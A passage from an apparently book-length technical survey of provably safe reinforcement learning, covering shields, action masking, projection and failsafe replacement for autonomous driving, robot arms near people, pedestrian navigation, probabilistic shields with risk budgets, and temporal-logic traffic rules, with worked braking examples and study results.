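Wang's 2022 driving comparison favoured projection over masking, but it is weak evidence because the masked agent had such a short list of actions.

In 2023, Ceusters and colleagues compared replacement with projection for managing a simulated energy system and found that replacement by a fallback policy performed better early in training. This agrees with the average quadrotor results, although a fallback policy for an energy system can contain much more knowledge of the task than a controller that only keeps a quadrotor in its safe set.

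No later benchmark appears to compare all three corrections on a shared safe set. More recent studies compare two of them, or variants of one. Their tasks, algorithms and reward scales differ, so their scores cannot be combined into a single ranking.

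## Moving obstacles: driving, flying and working near people

For the pendulum and the quadrotor, one control invariant set computed before training was enough. Cars and people move unpredictably, so the safety function has to cover everything they might do. Their movement can also take a robot from a safe state to an unsafe one while it stands still.

### A vehicle ahead in place of the wall

Suppose the robot, still moving at 6 m/s, has a vehicle 7 m ahead of it instead of a wall. The vehicle drives in the same direction at 4 m/s, and both can brake at up to 4 m/s². In the worst case, the vehicle brakes fully at once. It then stops after 4²/8 = 2 m, which gives the robot 9 m to stop in. The condition for a safe acceleration a becomes

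9 − 6 − a/2 ≥ (6 + a)²/8,

or a² + 16a + 12 ≤ 0. The safe actions now reach from −4 to about −0.79, whereas the limit for the wall was −2.

The extra room depends on how hard the vehicle is assumed to brake. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it stops after 1 m and the limit falls to about −1.37. A robot whose check still assumed 4 m/s² for the vehicle could execute −0.79 and then hit it at 2.8 m/s despite braking fully.

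With a single other vehicle, a fixed invariant set still exists if the state includes that vehicle's speed v_l. It consists of the states with d ≥ 0 and d ≥ (v² − v_l²)/8. But each additional road user adds dimensions to the state, and the number of road users keeps changing, so practical methods recompute the safe states for each new traffic situation.

### Set-based prediction

Set-based prediction applies reachability analysis to the other road users. For each future time interval, a program computes the whole region a vehicle could occupy, given limits on its speed and acceleration. An action is safe only if the robot stays out of all these regions. Checking only the most likely movement would not be enough, because a driver who does something unlikely could still cause a crash.

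If the vehicle ahead can accelerate or brake at 4 m/s², it will be between 9 and 13 m from the robot's present position after one second, and between 9 and 23 m after two. A robot following in the same lane only has to stay behind the near end of this range, while one crossing the vehicle's path has to avoid the whole range.

Traffic rules can make the regions smaller. For example, SPOT, the prediction program in Krasowski's driving studies, excludes driving backwards on a highway. The guarantee then holds only while others obey the rules that the prediction uses.

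The program computes new regions when new measurements arrive. If the assumed limits are correct, the new regions lie inside the old ones for the same future times, so a plan that was safe before the update is still safe. The induction in the safety proof needs this property. The property fails if an obstacle appears that the earlier prediction did not include, so the sensors must detect every obstacle while the robot can still avoid it.

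### Terminal sets that change with time

Because the predicted regions keep growing, a plan has to end in a state that stays safe. Standing still was always such a state in the wall example, but in traffic it depends on where the car stops. A car can stop safely behind another car in its lane, but not in the middle of a crossing.

An invariably safe set contains the states from which a vehicle can avoid collisions at all later times. It changes from one time step to the next because it depends on where the others could be by then. To save computing time, Krasowski's 2022 study of urban intersections uses only a part of this set, the invariably safe braking set. In this set, the car obeys the speed limit and keeps at least a safe distance from the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. Krasowski's 2020 highway study computes the safe distance between two vehicles as

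d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2a_max) + v_f · t_react,

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and the leading vehicle, a_max is 11.5 m/s² and the reaction time t_react is 0.32 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car needs 21.6 m behind a vehicle driving at 25 m/s, but only 9.6 m behind one driving at its own speed. In the second case only the reaction time counts, because the formula gives both vehicles equally good brakes.

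### Legal and passive safety

No controller can rule out every collision, since another driver can always run into a parked car. According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers therefore often weaken the requirement to legal or passive safety, which do not count unavoidable collisions caused by others. Legal safety means that the vehicle must not cause a collision, while passive safety means that the robot must be at rest before any contact.

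Without such a weaker requirement, there may be no safe action at all. If the vehicle ahead forces the robot to brake at 0.79 m/s² or more, but another car follows so closely that it would hit the robot if it braked at all, the safe action set is empty. Under legal safety, the driver behind is responsible for keeping a distance, so the robot can again choose any acceleration from −4 to −0.79 m/s². When the robot changes lanes, however, it must leave a safe distance to the car behind it in the new lane, because the robot would be at fault in a collision.

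### Lane changes on a highway

Krasowski's dissertation reprints two studies that use masking in road traffic. In the first, from 2020, Krasowski, Xiao Wang and Matthias Althoff trained an agent to choose whether to stay in its lane, change left or change right. For each manoeuvre, a planner generates a trajectory of up to 2.7 seconds and adds full braking at the end. The mask permits the manoeuvre if the car's path never overlaps the predicted regions and the car ends in an invariably safe state. The braking is used only for this check, and the car never carries it out. If no manoeuvre passes, a verified adaptive cruise control takes over.

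The team trained the agents with PPO on recorded traffic from German highways. In each scenario of about 12.5 seconds, they replaced one recorded car with the agent and used the car's final position as the goal. All agents received penalties for collisions and for driving too close, so training also discouraged unsafe driving in the unmasked agents. The table shows the results on scenarios not used in training.

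| Agent | Reached the goal | Caused a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, ordinary network | 97.1% | 0.8% |
| No mask, network with memory | 95.0% | 1.3% |
| Mask, ordinary network | 75.4% | 0% |
| Mask, network with memory | 87.5% | 0% |

The mask prevented all collisions but made the agents miss their goals more often. Using recorded traffic may have made this increase larger. The goals were the final positions of human drivers, who did not always keep the safe distance, so an agent that always keeps it may be unable to reach some goals. The recorded cars also could not react to the agent, for example by making room for it.

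Krasowski and co-authors then switched the mask on for agents that had trained without it. These agents caused no collisions and reached the goal in about 87 percent of scenarios, as often as the best agent that had trained with the mask. Agents that had trained with the mask collided in 23 and 27 percent of scenarios when it was switched off, compared with about 1 percent for agents that had never had one.

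Masked training converged after one million steps instead of three million, but each step took 49 times as long because the program had to plan and check every manoeuvre. Training therefore took about 16 times as long overall. When training in a simulator, adding the mask after training seems better here, but training on real roads would need the mask from the start.

### Urban intersections

The second study, by Krasowski, Yinqiang Zhang and Althoff (2022), deals with city traffic. The agent chooses from 63 actions, which combine three lane manoeuvres, three directions at the next intersection and seven accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s². The program removes meaningless actions, such as a change into a lane that does not exist, and verifies the rest. Each trajectory covers 0.4 seconds and ends in a failsafe manoeuvre, in which the car either brakes to a standstill or accelerates fully until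 it has left the intersection and then stops.

An action has to pass two checks:

- Lane safety uses invariably safe braking sets. The car must keep a safe distance to the vehicle ahead and, when it changes lanes, to the vehicles in the new lane.
- Intersection safety uses conflict zones, the areas where the car's lane overlaps a lane that another vehicle could take. The program computes the earliest time at which the other vehicle could arrive and treats the zone as blocked from then on. The car may enter only if it can leave the zone before that time.

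This second check is very cautious. The study assumes that vehicles can accelerate at up to 8 m/s². A vehicle 30 m from the zone and moving at 10 m/s would take 3 seconds at constant speed, but at full acceleration it could arrive in 1.8 seconds, or 2.2 if it keeps to a limit of 50 km/h. The check also assumes that a vehicle stopped 5 m from the zone could arrive in 1.1 seconds, even if its driver is waiting to let the agent pass.

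The team used about 5,000 scenarios recorded at three intersections in Aachen, without pedestrians or cyclists. They also trained agents with only one of the two checks to find out what each contributes. The table shows how often the agents reached the goal in the test scenarios, with the share of collisions they caused in brackets.

| Checks | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
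| Lane safety only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Intersection safety only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

Lane safety raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points at the first two sites and lowered it slightly at the third. Krasowski and co-authors suggest that the agent learns better when it has fewer and safer actions to choose from. Intersection safety lowered the success rate by 14 to 23 points, mainly because the check ignores right of way and treats the conflict zone as blocked even by a vehicle that has to yield.

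Neither check was enough on its own. Intersection safety alone hardly changed the average collision rate, and at the third site collisions were slightly more common with either check alone than with no check. Both are needed to cover every way the car could cause a collision.

The results probably overstate how well the method works. The team left out a fourth, more complex junction, where the agent with both checks mostly stood still. They also removed scenarios in which the car started outside the invariably safe set. This second exclusion follows from the proof, which requires a verified starting state, but other drivers may put a real car outside the set.

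### A robot arm next to a person

People are harder to predict than cars because they don't keep to lanes and can move their arms in any direction. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) use failsafe replacement for a six-joint robot arm at a table where a person is also working. They require a form of passive safety in which the arm must have stopped completely before the person can touch it.

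The agent chooses a new target position for the joints every 200 milliseconds, but the shield runs every 4 milliseconds. Each time, the shield checks the next short piece of the movement, followed by braking along the same path. It encloses the parts of the arm and the person's body in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. The person's capsules grow at 2 m/s, the maximum speed in the relevant industrial standard. If the arm's capsules don't overlap the person's before the arm stops, the arm may continue. Otherwise it follows the braking plan from the previous check.

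The frequent checks, which took 0.5 milliseconds each on average, let the arm work much closer to the person. A joint moving at its top speed of 2 rad/s needs at least 0.2 seconds to stop when decelerating at 10 rad/s², and in that time a hand can move 40 cm. A shield that verified each complete action in advance would have to allow another 0.2 seconds, in which case the hand could move 80 cm in total.

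Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using recorded movements of a person who walks to the table and works with a wrench. With random target positions, the unprotected agent caused dangerous collisions in about 20 percent of episodes and the shielded agent in none. Both reached the target in about 65 percent of episodes. In another 10 percent of the shielded agent's episodes, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which passive safety permits. Its remaining 25 percent ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way.

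In a second test, the person blocked the direct path to the target. The shielded agent learned to get around the person, but the unshielded agent never did, and it collided in almost every episode during the first half of training. Each collision ended the episode, so the shield also gave the agent more time to find a way around.

The study used no physical robot and only one recorded movement sequence, with varied positions and starting times. The proof covers any movement within the speed limit, provided the system can measure the person's position with a known error and the arm follows its planned path exactly.

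A robot that always stops before contact cannot hand anything to a person. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a collection of simulated tasks, adds a second shield mode, which slows the arm to 5 mm/s before contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) permits faster contact if the arm's kinetic energy stays below the limits for pain and injury. Those limits depend on the type of contact, so the shield first determines which type is possible. How strict the safety requirement should be depends on the task, and each relaxation gives the agent more safe actions.

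### Learned reachability among pedestrians

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can find the largest safe set among moving obstacles, but solving it for a new scene takes too long for a moving robot. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a dissertation from October 2026, Bojan Derajić solves many such problems beforehand and trains neural networks on the solutions. The networks only learn a correction:

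V̂(s) = c(s) − r̂(s), with r̂(s) ≥ 0.

Here c is the distance to the obstacle, which the program calculates directly, and r̂ is the network's estimate of the distance the robot needs to avoid a collision. For the robot driving towards the wall, the correct value of r is the stopping distance v²/8.

The form of the network's last layer guarantees that r̂ is never negative, so V̂ never exceeds the distance c. The learned safe set therefore cannot include a state in which the robot is already touching a known obstacle. This holds however inaccurate the network is, but it is all that Derajić proves about the learned sets. If the network estimates that the robot needs 2 m to stop from 6 m/s, when it actually needs 4.5 m, it rates a position 3 m from the wall as safe although a crash is unavoidable.

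Derajić uses the networks in two ways for moving obstacles, first as a terminal set for a planner that treats every obstacle's velocity as constant. In 100 simulated scenarios, a robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s had to get past six obstacles moving at 1 m/s. With a planning horizon of half a second, the planner with the terminal set succeeded in 76 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for a planner that only kept its distance from the predicted obstacles. With a horizon of three seconds, the rates were 82 and 74 percent. A good terminal set therefore helps most when the planning horizon is short. A physical robot avoided pedestrians crossing its path in all ten trials with the learned set and in four of ten with the simpler planner.

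The second use is a barrier function for projection. Derajić describes each obstacle by its position and movement relative to the robot. The conditions for a collision are then the same everywhere, so a single reachability problem covers all obstacles of the same type. Solving it took about 10 seconds, and training the network took under six minutes. For several pedestrians with barrier values h₁, …, hₘ, the filter uses

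h = −(1/β) ln(exp(−βh₁) + … + exp(−βhₘ)),

a smooth function that is always slightly below the smallest value. The optimisation therefore has only one barrier constraint, however many pedestrians there are. With β = 4, as in the experiments, the difference is at most 0.17 m for two pedestrians and 0.68 m for 15.

In simulation, pedestrians walked without avoiding the robot, which had a minimum speed of 0.25 m/s and so could not achieve passive safety by stopping. The robot crossed the area successfully in about 95 percent of runs with five pedestrians and 82 percent with 15, compared with 64 percent for the best competing method with 15. A simulated quadrotor succeeded in every run with five pedestrians and about 91 percent with 20, compared with 76 and 79 percent for two hand-designed barrier functions. In a flight test with five other drones as obstacles, the learned filter avoided a collision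 and both alternatives crashed, but this was a single scenario.

These are good results for dense crowds, but the failures show that the method gives no hard guarantee. Two pedestrians can block every escape route even if the robot could avoid either one alone. Pedestrians also sometimes turned more sharply than the model allowed, and the robot only detected them within 3.3 m. The filter always relaxes its constraint with a slack variable and a quadratic penalty, so its action can slightly violate the barrier condition even when a permitted action exists, and there is no guarantee for any step where the slack is positive.

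### How well each correction handles moving constraints

Projection is the hardest method to apply here because the solver needs the moving constraints in a mathematical form it can handle. Thumm and Althoff point out that such constraints are hard to write down for complex human movement. Kochdumper and colleagues applied projection in simulated traffic, but each obstacle added either-or choices to the optimisation.

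With a barrier function, the designer also has to decide what the filter should expect of the obstacle. For the robot behind the vehicle, h = d − (v² − v_l²)/8 is a valid barrier function with a current value of 4.5. Its rate of change is

v_l − v − va/4 + v_l·a_l/4,

where a_l is the acceleration of the vehicle ahead. With α(h) = h and the worst case a_l = −4, the condition permits accelerations up to −1. If the filter inserts the observed value a_l = 0 instead, the limit is about +1.67. This is safe only if the filter can respond as soon as the vehicle brakes. A robot that decides once per second would travel 6.8 m at this acceleration and need another 7.3 m to stop, although it has only 9 m in total.

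Derajić's filter uses the obstacle's observed movement, which makes it less cautious but reliant on frequent and accurate measurements. The exact value function already accounts for the worst case, so a suitable action would still be available whatever the obstacle does next.

Predictive filters depend on the previous plan remaining valid. If a filter predicts that the vehicle ahead will keep its speed and be at 15 m after two seconds, but the vehicle brakes and stops at 9 m, a plan that ended safely behind the predicted position may end in a crash. Set-based prediction avoids this because the plan must already allow for the vehicle stopping at 9 m. But this makes the filter more cautious, and its terminal set still has to be recomputed for each new prediction.

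Masking works well when the agent chooses among a few manoeuvres, because the program can check each one against the predicted regions without needing a formula for the safe set. In the highway study, this took considerable computation even with three manoeuvres. With continuous actions, the program would have to compute a new safe action set every time the obstacles moved. *X-Safe* (2026) applies masking to robot arms, but it offers only probabilistic guarantees and is limited to nearly static surroundings.

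Failsafe replacement adapts most easily to moving obstacles because the program only has to check one proposed action and one braking plan, so Thumm and Althoff could repeat the check 250 times per second with a person moving nearby.

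## Disturbances, model error and noisy sensing

A hard guarantee is a proof about a model. It carries over to a real robot or car only under four conditions:

- The model is conformant, which means that its predicted set of behaviours contains everything the real system can do.
- Every disturbance stays within its assumed bounds.
- The true state lies within a known distance of the measured one.
- The check finishes before the system needs an action, or a verified action is ready if it does not.

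If any of these fails, the system can crash even though the proof contains no mistake.

### Conformance checking

A conformant model can be much simpler than the real system. According to Krasowski and colleagues, it may leave out detail as long as its predicted sets cover both the system's randomness and the engineers' lack of knowledge. The braking robot's model contains only distance and speed, so on the unknown slope, one disturbance of up to 1 m/s² has to cover the slope, worn brakes and everything else the model leaves out.

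Conformance checking compares a model with bounded disturbances to recordings of the real system. For each recorded step, a program computes every state the model allows after the recorded action, then tests whether the recorded next state is among them. For example, if a robot was commanded to accelerate at −4 m/s² for one second but slowed by only 2.8 m/s, the disturbance was 1.2 m/s². Engineers would have to raise any smaller disturbance bound to at least 1.2 m/s².

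A model that passes covers all the recorded behaviour, but future behaviour may differ. Suppose 1,000 recorded braking manoeuvres all stayed within the bound. If conditions remain the same, we can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.3 percent of future manoeuvres will exceed it. But at a rate of 0.3 percent, there would still be a 95 percent chance of at least one violation in the next 1,000 manoeuvres. If conditions change, for example because the floor is wet for the first time, the recordings provide no bound on the violation rate.

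More data reduce the 0.3 percent but never bring it to zero. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) makes the same point about finite-state models, where no number of samples can prove that an unobserved transition is impossible. A common workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If this minimum is 1 percent, the chance of missing a given transition in 1,000 samples is about 0.004 percent. A hard bound on a disturbance also needs an assumption from outside the data, such as a limit on how steep the slopes in the building are.

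### Measurement error and late results

On level ground, the robot measures a distance of 7 m to the wall while moving at 6 m/s. If the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, the check has to assume that the wall is 6.5 m away:

6.5 − 6 − a/2 ≥ (6 + a)²/8.

This gives a² + 16a + 32 ≤ 0, so the limit moves from −2 to about −2.34. If the true speed may also be 0.1 m/s higher than measured, the limit is about −2.48.

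The next measurement can make every action look unsafe. Suppose the first measurement was correct and the robot executes −2.34. One second later it is 2.17 m from the wall and needs 1.67 m to stop. If the sensor now shows 1.9 m, the check uses a distance of 1.4 m and rejects even full braking.

The robot is still safe, because the previous check covered every position that the first measurement allowed. Even from 6.5 m, applying −2.34 and then braking fully would have stopped the robot at the wall. The program therefore needs the braking plan it stored at the previous step. Alternatively, it could combine the two measurements. The first implies that at least 1.67 m remain, which rules out 1.4 m, so full braking passes the check again.

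Computation time has a similar effect. If the check takes 0.1 seconds and the robot keeps its speed during that time, the wall is only 6.4 m away when the new action begins. An acceleration of −2 would then leave the robot 1.4 m from the wall at 4 m/s, but it needs 2 m to stop. The check should therefore start from the state predicted for when the action begins, which lowers the limit to about −2.41. If the result comes too late, the robot follows the stored plan.

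### When disturbances have no bound

If the disturbance on the slope follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², it exceeds the assumed bound of 1 m/s² in about 4.6 percent of steps. Raising the bound to 2 m/s² would reduce this to 0.006 percent, but full braking would then guarantee a deceleration of only 2 m/s². The robot would need 9 m to stop from 6 m/s, so with the wall 7 m away, no action would pass the check.

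Krasowski and colleagues write that hard guarantees are generally impossible when disturbances are unbounded. They consider probabilistic methods especially useful when engineers cannot bound disturbances, model errors or measurement errors.

### Risk at each step and risk over a whole run

Heck and colleagues use a small Markov decision process to show why probabilistic shields are difficult to design. In the first state, the agent can take a shortcut, which fails with probability 0.1, or a detour, which never fails. If the agent doesn't fail, it moves to a second state with the same choice, and then to a third, where the only action fails with probability 0.1. The permitted probability of failure in this example is 0.2.

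| Choices | Probability of failure over the run |
|---|---|
| Two detours | 0.1 |
| One shortcut and one detour | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| Two shortcuts | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

A shield that limits the risk at each step calculates a risk of 0.19 for the first shortcut, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, so it permits the shortcut. In the second state, it calculates 0.19 again because it ignores the risk the agent has already taken. The agent can therefore take both shortcuts and exceed the limit.

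Lowering the limit at each step to 0.15 would prevent this, but it would also forbid a single shortcut, which is acceptable.

Since no shield can both enforce such a limit and allow every policy that respects it, Heck and colleagues developed several compromises.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of avoidable risk. Here the allowance is 0.1, the difference between the limit of 0.2 and the unavoidable risk of 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09 of it. The agent reaches the second state with probability 0.9, so the second shortcut would add 0.081. The shield blocks it because the total would exceed the allowance.

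This works here because the agent can follow only one path without failing. In the earlier counterexample, with two equally likely states and a limit of 0.5, the failing action uses exactly 0.5 of the allowance in either state. The optimistic shield permits it in both, so the agent can fail every time.

The pessimistic shield assumes the agent behaves as dangerously as possible wherever its choices have not been observed. In the shortcut example, the shield starts from the worst case of 0.271 and permits risk only after the agent has lowered this by at least 0.071. A detour in the first state lowers it by 0.081, so the agent may then take the second shortcut. This shield always respects the limit, but it never permits the first shortcut, even for an agent that would take the detour later.

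A saturated shield permits only policies that stay within the limit, and no other policy could be added safely. In the counterexample, such a shield could permit the failing action in one of the two states and forbid it in the other. To approximate a saturated shield, a program starts with a shield that permits no avoidable risk and works through recorded decisions. It permits each decision only if the most dangerous policy then available would still stay within the limit.

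The program can also use decisions from the agent's own episodes, but it must update the shield between episodes. If it updated the shield during an episode, it could allow the failing action in whichever of the two states the agent reached, so the agent would again always fail.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on three grid worlds and a power management task. The table shows two examples with an agent trained only for reward. The first figure is the probability of failure, and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

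| Shield | Drone delivery, limit 0.2 | Power management, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidable risk | 0 / 21% | 0 / 77% |
| Limit on the added risk of each step | 0.240 / 100% | 0.479 / 100% |
| Built between episodes | 0.160 / 54% | 0.047 / 84% |
| Built from recorded runs | 0.200 / 66% | 0.050 / 85% |
| Built from recorded runs, ignoring history | 0.054 / 24% | 0.044 / 84% |

In both examples, the limit on each step did not change the agent's behaviour. Remembering past choices helped a lot on the drone task but made little difference for power management. All of these shields require exact transition probabilities.

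### Carrying a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the remaining risk budget to the agent's state. With each action, the agent chooses a budget for every state that could follow. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget. A failure state counts as a budget of 1, and no state may receive less than its unavoidable risk of failure.

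In the shortcut example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, its budget q in the second state must satisfy 0.1 · 1 + 0.9q ≤ 0.2, so q is at most 0.111. The second shortcut requires a budget of 0.19, so the agent can only take the detour. If the agent takes the detour first, it keeps the full 0.2 and may take the second shortcut.

This method avoids the impossibility result because the agent provides more information. In the counterexample, the agent must assign budgets to both states before it knows which one it will reach. Budgets of 1 and 0 average 0.5, so it may fail in one state but not in the other. The shield can then allow the best policy that respects the limit, apart from a small loss if the estimates of unavoidable risk are imprecise. These estimates must never be too low. Ordinary value iteration, the standard algorithm for computing them, approaches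 the true risk from below, so the method uses variants that provide an upper bound.

### Intervals of transition probabilities

When engineers estimate the probabilities from data, an error can make a shield unsafe. Suppose they estimate that each risky step in the shortcut example fails with probability 0.07, when the true value is 0.1. A shield based on this estimate would calculate the risk of two shortcuts as 1 − 0.93³ ≈ 0.196 and permit both, although their true risk is 0.271.

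The robust shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses an interval for each probability and applies the budget rule to the worst value in each interval. If the interval is 0.08 to 0.12, even one shortcut could have a risk of 1 − 0.88² ≈ 0.226, so the shield forbids both. If more data lower the upper end to 0.105, the worst-case risk of one shortcut falls to 0.199, and the shield permits it.

All intervals have to be correct at the same time, so larger models need more data. If an action never failed in 1,000 samples, the interval for its failure probability reaches 0.37 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the model has 1,000 transitions and the 95 percent confidence must apply to all their intervals together, the upper end rises to about 1.05 percent.

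The method assumes that the safety-relevant part of the system has finitely many states, and that either the possible transitions or a minimum probability for each possible transition is known. It guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that every policy that follows the shield stays within the permitted risk. This confidence applies once, to the whole dataset, so if the data are misleading, the guarantee may fail in every later run.

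In tests on two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, the robust shields met the required safety level at every sample size where the program could build them. With few samples on one version of Pacman, the intervals were too wide to build a shield. A shield based on single estimates often missed the safety level with small and medium samples, although the agent using it often earned high rewards. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the tests could reveal large failures but not confirm that the risk stayed within a small permitted limit.

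### Shields that learn during training

The robust shield needs samples of every action in every state before training, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a real system. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead collects the data while the agent learns. It assumes that the possible transitions are known and only their probabilities are missing. The method re-estimates the probabilities and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

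The shield permits an action if its risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5 percent, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible after taking it. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available.

A shield built early in training may block a harmless action because there are no data on it, and the agent then never collects any. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield in 5 percent of steps and choose at random from all actions, which rules out a safety guarantee during training. Only one of the three estimation methods they tested provides intervals with a stated confidence (90 percent in their experiments), and it is not their default method.

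The experiments covered five environments, with 100 agents trained for each setting. In one environment, the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing. The final policy failed in 99.2 percent of episodes without a shield and in 3.9 percent with the default adaptive shield. With a shield based on the true probabilities, it failed in 4.5 percent of episodes but earned an average reward of 19.9, compared with 8.3 with the adaptive shield.

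In an aircraft task, the adaptive shield's final policies failed in 8.3 percent of episodes, more than the 5 percent allowed per look-ahead. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agents had found an imperfect route early, and the cautious shield kept them on it because there was less data on better routes.

In another environment, risk can build up beyond the look-ahead. The agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at each of 100 steps. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield permitted the risky road, and the final policies failed in 40.1 percent of episodes. They never failed when the look-ahead was 100 steps or more.

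### Probabilistic invariant sets

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic version of control invariant sets, which requires only that some policy can keep the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If the system is still inside after N steps, the same guarantee applies for another N steps, but the risk accumulates. With N = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of staying inside for 100 steps is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

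The method computes a safe set from data, without knowing the dynamics. It assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions of the state and action. The weights are unknown but the same everywhere, so data from one state help estimate the transition probabilities at others. The method uses regression to estimate how likely the system is to stay inside the set after each action, then subtracts a margin for estimation error. It needs a small safe set to start from and a finite list of actions.

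The confidence statement applies to a set chosen in advance. If a program searches for a large set and tests it on the same data, it may select one that looks safe only by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one dataset to find a candidate set and an independent one to certify it. Every further update needs new certification data. The chance of at least one error also grows with each certification, reaching 64 percent after 20 independent certifications that each have a 5 percent chance of error.

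Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. They trained two algorithms, DQN and SARSA. For each algorithm, 9 of 30 training runs were free of violations without the shield, and all 30 were with it. With the shield, the number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for DQN but fell from 23 to 20 for SARSA. The shield restricts fast movements near the border of the safe set, but the car needs speed to climb the hill.

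These results don't test the confidence statement, because the experiment used a hand-tuned parameter for the error margin instead of the theoretical confidence level, and the car's equations of motion contained no random disturbances.

### Conformal reachability

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to compute error bounds that hold with at least a chosen probability. Suppose a program predicts 900 new runs, measures the largest error in each and sorts the results. If the permitted error rate is 10 percent, it uses the 811th smallest error as its bound. The largest error in a further run from the same conditions then stays within the bound with probability at least 90 percent. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but the bound is wider.

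Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine these bounds with reachability analysis. They train a neural network to predict the system's movement, enlarge each predicted state by the error bound and test whether the resulting sets touch an unsafe region. They repeat this for N starting states. If a fraction x of these pass, the probability that a run under this policy is safe is at least

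(x − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ),

where α is the permitted error rate of the predictions. The square root allows for having tested only N starting states, and δ is the chance that this allowance is too small.

The experiments used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every starting state passes, the formula gives only 0.97 · 0.9 · 0.95 ≈ 0.83. This is much weaker than a hard guarantee, but it needs no assumptions about the form of the dynamics.

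The theorem assumes that future runs start under the same conditions as the test runs, and that the error bound holds with 90 percent probability from every starting state. Conformal prediction normally guarantees this probability only on average across starting states. The difference matters little when nearly all states pass. On average, at most 10 percent of runs can exceed their error bounds, so one can subtract 0.1 from x instead of multiplying x by 0.9, which gives almost the same result.

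Ma and colleagues trained policies to earn reward while keeping these sets small and safe, and compared them with five other safe learning methods in seven settings. On a task where a cart balances a pole, their policy was guaranteed to stay safe with high probability for at least 50 steps, while the others had no useful guarantee beyond 20. On some drone tasks, competing policies had equally good guarantees, but only because the drone barely moved.

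This method verifies a finished policy for a limited number of steps. It does not check individual actions during operation, so it protects neither the training process nor a policy that keeps learning.

### What each correction does when a bound is wrong

The three corrections give the same guarantee only while the safety function's assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, whether the system crashes can depend on which safe action the correction selects.

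For the robot on the unknown slope, the check assumes a disturbance of at most 1 m/s² and accepts accelerations from −4 to about −3.38 m/s². Suppose the slope actually pushes the robot forward at 1.3 m/s². The policy proposes +1 m/s², a safeguard corrects it, and the robot applies the corrected acceleration for one second before braking fully.

| Correction | Acceleration in the first second | Distance left after one second | Distance needed to stop |
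|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −3.38 | 2.04 m | 2.85 m |
| Box mask | −3.61 | 2.15 m | 2.52 m |
| Random replacement, on average | −3.69 | 2.19 m | 2.42 m |
| Full braking | −4 | 2.35 m | 2.02 m |

Only full braking always prevents the crash. A random safe action would prevent it in about 30 percent of cases, when the acceleration is below −3.81. A masked agent can choose any acceleration in the safe range, including −4, so whether it crashes depends on its policy.

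Fisac and colleagues argue for steering away from the border of the safe set because of this situation. Keeping a distance from the border also gives the system time to notice the error. After one second of projection, the robot is moving at 3.92 m/s, but the limit under the model is 3.62 m/s. A program that compares predictions with measurements can detect this and trigger full braking, but too late for the robot to stop in time.

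The argument assumes that the action with the largest margin in the model is also the safest in reality. For the robot and the wall, this is almost certainly true. But on an icy bend, a car whose model overestimates tyre grip might skid under full braking but stay on the road with a gentler correction.

Projection would also have stopped the robot in time with a stricter check. A check designed for disturbances of up to 1.3 m/s² would have accepted only accelerations of −3.81 m/s² or lower.

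## Traffic rules and other requirements over time

At a four-way stop, the car that arrives first may go first. Once two cars have stopped at their lines, their positions and speeds are the same whichever arrived first. No list of forbidden positions and speeds can express this rule, because it depends on what happened earlier. Krasowski's urban driving study left right of way out of its intersection check, which made the check very cautious.

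### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic can express such rules. The requirements for the hot-water tank needed the operator G ("always"), and traffic rules also use F ("eventually") and U ("until"). F p is true if p holds at one or more future steps, and p U r is true if p holds at every step until r holds.

For our car, the rule at the four-way stop is

G(our car arrives second → (our car waits U the other car has left)).

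Strictly, "until" also requires the other car to leave eventually, which our car cannot ensure. A safeguard can only enforce that our car never goes first.

As with the tank, an automaton can record the relevant history. It needs three states for this rule: "free", "waiting" and "violated". It switches to "waiting" when our car reaches its line while the other car is already standing at its own. It switches back to "free" when the other car has left. If our car drives off while the automaton is in "waiting", it switches to "violated" and stays there.

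The enlarged state is the pair (s, q), where s describes the cars and q is the state of the automaton. After each action, the automaton moves to

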